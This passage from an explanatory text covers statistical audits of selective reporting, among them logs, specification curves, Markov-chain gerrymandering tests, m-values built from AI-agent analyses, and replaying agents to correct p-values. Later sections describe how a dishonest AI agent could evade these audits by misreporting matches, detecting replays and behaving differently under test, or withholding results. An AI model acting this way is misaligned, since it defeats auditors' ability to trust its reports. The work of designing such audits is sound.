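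Epoch AI now keeps a public list of solutions from any source. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) separates the official runs, Epoch AI's other attempts and outside solutions. Adding them together would make the 3% success rate look like 25%. For some of its own solutions, Epoch AI also links to the transcript, which includes the model's reasoning and the code it ran. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI complains that AI companies have produced the most impressive results but disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

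### What never reaches the log

A log covers only work done inside the recorded system, so it omits any analysis that the generator considered but never ran. An economist who knows a dataset well can often guess that adding a certain control variable would ruin her result, so she leaves it out. An AI agent can do the same. A transcript of its reasoning might reveal this, but the model may not write down every idea it considers.

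Sometimes the generator can work out the result of a test it never ran. Suppose a researcher using the encrypted hospital data finds a correlation of 0.9 between weight and blood pressure, and another of 0.9 between blood pressure and heart strain. A standard inequality then implies that the correlation between weight and heart strain is at least 0.62. She has learned a third result, but the log contains only two tests. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recognise this kind of leak. They suggest that the servers could reveal only whether each result is significant, which would make such guesses harder but the results less useful.

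Work done elsewhere is a bigger problem. The reporting duty for US trials excludes the earliest phase of testing in people and any study with no connection to the United States. Shin warns that a language model may remember events from the period of the later data, in which case those data aren't a fresh test of its script. Similarly, a company that had privately proved one of the Erdős conjectures could train its model on the proof, and the model would then solve the problem on its first recorded attempt.

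Attempts at proofs and bridge designs are especially hard to record in full because the generator may need only the requirements from the reader. A contractor can generate a million bridge designs on its own computers, pick one, and then pretend to find it on the third try in the city's recorded system. The city would see a complete, unaltered log of three designs and conclude that the contractor had hardly any choice. The log would leave the city worse off, because without it the city would at least have remained suspicious.

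The city could make this harder by withholding something the contractor needs, such as the detailed riverbed survey, until the contractor's program is running on the city's computers with no outside connection. Designs prepared earlier might then fail the check. But if the contractor can guess roughly what the riverbed looks like, it can still supply a program already tuned to produce the kind of bridge it wants.

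## Rebuilding the set of results not shown

A city that doesn't trust its contractor's log can generate other bridge designs and compare the contractor's design with them. Suppose the city's engineers produce 999 valid designs by the process an honest contractor would use, and the contractor's bridge costs more to maintain than all but nine of them. An honest contractor's design would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would be among the ten most expensive only 1% of the time.

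The city can do this without seeing anything the contractor left out. But it has to know which property to compare, and it needs a fair sample of the valid set, which can be very hard to get.

### Listing the choices

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every defensible option for each analytic choice and run all the combinations. For example, six outcomes, two measures of immigration, five sets of control variables and four statistical models make 240 analyses. A specification curve plots the results from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each one underneath it. Readers can then see where the published result falls and which choices would change it.

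Rebuilding the set of results that a paper did not show used to be too much work for most research teams. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave the work to AI agents. One agent lists the choices behind a published paper. A second rates each option as valid or invalid and decides how to test for significance, before anyone has computed an estimate. A third runs the remaining combinations of valid options, and a fourth checks the third's work. The agents produced 1,755 estimates for ten studies from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper.

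The agents reproduced every paper's original estimates. But in seven of the ten papers, at most 30% of the valid combinations gave a significant result in the published direction. Five papers described their findings as robust in ways their own data didn't support. These figures depend on which options the agents rated valid. In three papers, the agents rated the authors' own main choice invalid, and the authors might well disagree.

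A specification curve can cover only the choices on its list. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Bertran and colleagues had AI analysts study the same data. When Bertran's team sorted the analysts' decisions into a fixed list of categories, about a third of the 1,120 items didn't fit, and at least one decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. Balaji and colleagues instead build the list from the analysts' code, which also reveals decisions that an analyst made but left out of the write-up.

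A list of options can also be too long. Someone who wants an odd result to look ordinary can add weak options that give similar results, and the curve will then show many results close to it.

### Random steps from an electoral map

An electoral map divides a state into districts, which must meet legal rules such as having nearly equal populations. A huge number of maps meet these rules, so a party that draws the map can look for one that wins it extra seats and still passes every legal check.

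An auditor can explore the valid maps at random, since listing them all isn't possible. Starting from the proposed map, the auditor picks a small area on the border between two districts, moves it from one to the other, and keeps the change if the new map still meets the rules. Repeating this gives a random walk through valid maps. After enough steps, the walk would no longer depend on where it started, and its maps would be a fair sample. Nobody has proved how many steps that takes for electoral maps.

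Chikina, Frieze and Pegden found a test that doesn't require knowing this, which they published in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (2016). Give each map a score for how strongly it favours one party. If the proposed map is among the most extreme fraction ε of the maps visited, the result is significant at

√(2ε).

If the walk visits a million maps and only 50 of them, counting the proposed one, favour the party at least as much as the proposed map does, then ε = 1/20,000 and the auditor can report a p-value of √(1/10,000), or 0.01.

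A fair sample of a million independent maps would have given a p-value of 1/20,000. The walk gives a weaker result because its maps may all resemble the one it started from.

The theorem requires the walk to be reversible, meaning that in the long run it goes from map A to map B as often as from B to A. The auditor must also fix the number of steps in advance, to avoid stopping the walk whenever the proposed map happens to look extreme. The test's hypothesis is that the proposed map is a random draw from the distribution the walk would eventually settle into.

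To prove this, let p(A) be the chance that map A is among the most extreme fraction ε of the maps on a walk that starts from A. Suppose A appears somewhere on a walk that starts from a random map. Because the walk is reversible, the maps before A and the maps after A form two independent walks that both start from A. Each is shorter than the full walk, so it contains fewer maps that could match A's score. So with probability at least p(A)², few enough maps on both sides match A's score to put A among the most extreme fraction 2ε of the whole walk.

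Only a fraction 2ε of the places in a walk can hold its most extreme 2ε of maps, so the average of p² over all maps is at most 2ε. Since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, the average of p is at most √(2ε). This average is the chance that a random map would look so extreme.

The same argument gives a stronger test. If a share α of all maps have a p(A) of at least x, then αx² is at most 2ε, so x is at most √(2ε/α). For ε = 1/20,000 and α = 1%, this bound is 10%. So unless the proposed map is among the 1% of maps most likely to come out extreme, it has at most a 10% chance of coming out extreme in any one walk, and at most a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in all of five independent walks.

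*Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (2019), by Chikina, Frieze, Mattingly and Pegden, uses this approach to report how unusual a map is (here, in the top 1%) separately from how strong the evidence is (one in 100,000). Experts have used these tests in court cases over maps in Pennsylvania and North Carolina.

*Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) treats such an outlier as a partisan gerrymander, a map drawn to favour a party. The theorem shows only that the map wasn't a random draw from the walk's distribution. Nobody draws electoral maps at random, and an honest mapmaker might have tried to keep towns whole, which could unintentionally help the party whose voters are more spread out. The auditor can add that requirement to the walk and repeat the test. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden did this kind of check to see whether their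 results depended on their choice of constraints.

A biased map can still pass, because the theorem limits only false alarms. If the party finds a map whose neighbours are all about as biased, the walk could take a very long time to reach a fairer one, and the proposed map would look ordinary.

The city could test its footbridge in a similar way by making small random changes to the contractor's design, rerunning the check after each one, and comparing the maintenance costs. The contractor wouldn't have to cooperate or hand over a log.

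### How unusual an analysis is

Data analyses are harder to sample with small random steps, because a program can't easily check whether each new analysis is still defensible. Miao and colleagues use AI agents to produce and review alternative analyses. They then compute the m-value, which measures how far a reported result lies from the middle of the alternatives' results.

Let Π be a probability distribution over analyses that pass review, and let T be the result that a random analysis from Π gives on the actual data. The m-value of a reported result t is

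m(t) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}.

If 4% of the analyses give a result as low as the reported one, for example, m is 0.08, twice that share. The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test. Unlike a p-value, which compares the result with what the same analysis would give on other data, an m-value compares it with what other analyses would give on the same data.

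The m-value has a known false-alarm rate if the reported analysis is a random draw from Π. The reported result is then equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution, so m is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. About 5% of such analyses will have an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues estimate Π by a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the question about immigration and the welfare state, it went as follows:

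1. A language model wrote descriptions of researchers with different beliefs, here for immigration, against it and neutral.
2. Twenty agents worked under each description. Each fitted 100 models and logged them all, which gave about 6,000 specifications.
3. Other agents reviewed every specification, not just the ones the analysts would have reported, and 4,392 passed.
4. The m-value of any published result is twice the share of these 4,392 that lie at least as far out on the same side.

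Miao and colleagues measured each of the 4,392 results by its Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, which counts as significant beyond about 2 in either direction. The middle 95% ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The same data can therefore give strong evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare or significant evidence that it increases it, depending on which acceptable analysis someone runs. Measured as effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who relies on one paper's confidence interval misses most of the uncertainty.

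The direction of the result was also quite predictable. Analyses that measured immigration as a stock of residents mostly gave negative results, and those that measured it as a yearly flow were more likely to give positive ones. A program given only the lists of choices behind one positive and one negative analysis could tell which was which 92% of the time.

Miao and colleagues then applied the m-value to 897 estimates that 42 human teams reported in the earlier immigration project. If these had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

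The whole set of alternatives cost about $100, and an auditor can use it to test every published claim on the same question. A set rebuilt with another company's model matched the original on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human estimates, but two sets that each flagged 13.5% of the estimates at random would match 77% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the two sets ranked the human estimates in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93.

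### Who supplies the alternatives

The human teams may have landed in the tails because they thought of approaches that the agents didn't. About a fifth of the human estimates used a type of statistical model that never appeared in the agents' set. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents on a stock market dataset, repeating an earlier study of human teams, and found that the agents explored a narrower range of methods than people had. If that is also true of the immigration question, many human results would look extreme even if no team had selected among its results. Miao and colleagues also left out the teams with moderate views, whose results might have been more typical.

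In the same stock market experiment, each family of models also favoured particular measures, and most of the disagreement was between families. Someone who samples alternatives with only one family will therefore get a set skewed towards that family's usual choices.

*Inference after coding agents*, by Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, points out that adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona could make an unusual anti-immigration result look ordinary. If the auditor has 1,000 alternatives and ten are as negative as the reported result, m is 0.02. If the extra persona adds 200 alternatives and 60 of them are that negative, the total becomes 70 out of 1,200 and m rises to about 0.12, though neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed.

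Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated set of alternatives, and they want researchers to report how they produced it. An auditor dealing with an untrusted generator should also fix the models, prompts and personas before seeing its result, and shouldn't let the generator suggest any of them.

Even with a good set of alternatives, a generator can be quite selective without being flagged. On the immigration question, it could report any result with a Z-statistic between −5.3 and 2.9 and still have an m-value above 0.05. A lobby group on either side could therefore publish a significant result that supports its cause, and neither result would count as unusual in the audit.

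An unusual result can also be the best one. Suppose 98 out of 100 analysts use a standard method that suits the data badly, and the other two use a better method that gives a much lower estimate. The better analysis will have an m-value of 0.04 or less, so an auditor who rejected every result with a low m-value would reject it. Gao and Xiao reduce this problem by having an agent rate each option on its merits before anyone sees a result, so that a bad method isn't favored just because it is common. An auditor can also treat a low m-value as a reason to ask the generator for an explanation, which a good unusual analysis should have.

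### Replaying the agent

When the generator is an AI agent, the auditor can rerun it on different data and see whether it makes the same choice. Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to correct a reported p-value for selection, without needing to know which other analyses the agent considered.

Suppose an agent reports one analysis, and the effect it tests for isn't real. If someone had fixed this analysis in advance, its p-value would be at or below any number u with probability u. But readers see the analysis only when the agent selects it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a p-value this low, given that the agent selected the analysis, is

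Pr(p ≤ u | selected) = u × Pr(selected | p ≤ u) / Pr(selected).

The fraction on the right is the selection multiplier. It measures how much more often the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is that low than it does in general. Setting u to the p-value that the agent reported gives

corrected p = reported p × selection multiplier.

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

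Gunsilius and colleagues give an example with two analyses. The agent looks at the first one's p-value, selects that analysis with probability 1 − p, and otherwise selects the second. With no real effect, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent selects the first analysis half the time overall. When p is at most u, it selects it with an average probability of 1 − u/2. The multiplier is therefore (1 − u/2)/(1/2), or 2 − u, and the corrected p-value is

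u(2 − u) = 2u − u².

At u = 0.05 this is 0.0975, so when this agent reports the first analysis, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 9.75% of the time. Running two independent tests and reporting the one with the lower p-value would give the same rate, but this agent never looks at the second p-value.

To estimate the multiplier for a real agent, the auditor draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's reported analysis on each, which takes little work because the agent has already written the code. The auditor sorts the samples into two groups by whether the p-value is at least as low as the one the agent reported. The auditor then gives samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and counts how often they choose the reported analysis.

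On the immigration data, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a negative effect with p = 0.0123. Gunsilius and colleagues replayed the agent on 1,000 samples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 samples where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.0123 or lower (15.8%) and in 32 of the other 500 (6.4%).

Without a real effect, only 1.23% of datasets would give such a low p-value, so the agent's overall rate of choosing this analysis is

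0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% = 6.5%.

Dividing 15.8% by this gives a multiplier of 2.42, which raises the p-value to about 0.03. The result is still significant after allowing for the limited number of replays.

Gunsilius and colleagues also gave an agent a classic dataset on fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked it for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify.

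| Data | Chose the same analysis when the p-value was as low | Chose it when the p-value was higher | Multiplier | Reported p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 79 of 500 | 32 of 500 | 2.42 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| Minimum wage | 143 of 1,135 | 133 of 1,850 | 1.72 | 0.025 | 0.043 |

For the minimum wage, the upper limit on the corrected p-value was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed their test.

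The number of analyses an agent says it tried is an unreliable basis for correction, though asking for it may seem simpler than replaying the agent. A stronger model given the minimum wage data corrected for its own count without being asked. It counted 26 analyses, and the correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But on other samples the same model counted anywhere from 6 to 194, and across the replays it reported 129 different analyses. Its list of 26 therefore left out many analyses that it would have reported on other data, yet correcting for those 26 alone left almost no evidence for the finding. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053, because it adjusts only for how much the model's choice of analysis depended on the result.

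In simulations with no real effect, the replay test cut the agents' false-positive rate from 98% to about 5%. But when the simulations included an effect that a test fixed in advance would detect 79% of the time, the replay test detected it about half the time.

The m-value and the replay correction can disagree, since an agent can choose an analysis because of its result and still end up with one that many other analysts would have reported. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for the immigration analysis in the table, using 811 analyses by newer agents with positive, negative and neutral views of immigration. The m-value was 0.23, so the result was quite ordinary, but the agent was still much more likely to report the analysis when the result was significant.

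### Replaying an agent that has something to hide

One of the replay correction's formal assumptions, "Trust your agent", is that the agent's code does what the agent claims, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that it correctly judges whether two analyses are the same. In the immigration test, each replayed agent decided for itself whether it had repeated the original analysis. A dishonest agent could falsely report matches on the samples with high p-values, which would lower the multiplier towards 1.

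The auditor can take that decision away from the agent. For the minimum wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model compare the analyses, and an auditor could also compare the code. It is harder to make sure that the agent behaves in a replay as it did originally. The method assumes that the agent's selection on small samples is a good guide to its selection on the full data. An honest agent might break this assumption just by searching harder when it has more data.

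A dishonest agent that noticed the replay could defeat it by selecting freely on the full data and sticking to a default analysis on anything smaller. In early trials, agents noticed that the description of the data didn't match the smaller sample, so the team had to rewrite the description each time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the original minimum wage study in 18.7% of its logs. An agent that knows this study covered 410 restaurants, and finds only 150 in its file, has good reason to suspect a test. But Claude's multiplier was close to 1 and stayed there when the team disguised the data, so there is no sign that it was gaming the replay.

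The method also works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often when replayed. In the no-effect simulations, 19 of 99 analyses never came up again in any replay, so no multiplier could be calculated for them. In such cases, Gunsilius and colleagues set the corrected p-value to 1 by convention. This is safe against a dishonest generator, but an honest agent with an unusual idea would also lose its finding.

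A company that uses an agent can select results outside the part that the auditor replays. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the instructions to the agent don't depend on the data. But a company could try twenty sets of instructions, keep the set that gave the best result, and hand the auditor only that set. If the agent followed those instructions the same way every time, its multiplier would be 1, and the company's choice among the twenty results would go uncorrected.

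This method can't detect a fixed preference, even if everyone is truthful. Suppose an agent always measures immigration as a flow to get a positive result, since flows tend to give one. It makes that choice whether or not the p-value is low, so its multiplier is 1. The same would be true of the company that studied blood pressure instead of survival.

### Results that only the generator can find

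Suppose the contractor has found a footbridge design that costs half as much to maintain as any the city's engineers can produce, but keeps it private and shows the city an average one. When the engineers generate 999 alternatives, the contractor's bridge ranks in the middle, so it passes the audit. A random walk from that design would help only if it reached the cheaper one, which might take more steps than any computer could manage.

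The m-value has the same limit, because the auditor's agents can propose only analyses they think of. If a company has a much more capable AI system than the auditor, the most important unshown results may be those only the company's system could produce. Replaying that system doesn't reveal them either if the system withholds them every time.

The auditor must also be able to measure the property the generator selects for. This is easy for an electoral map, because anyone can use past votes to count the seats each party would have won. But an auditor who compared a proposed elliptic curve with a million alternatives couldn't score them for a weakness that only the curve's author knew about.
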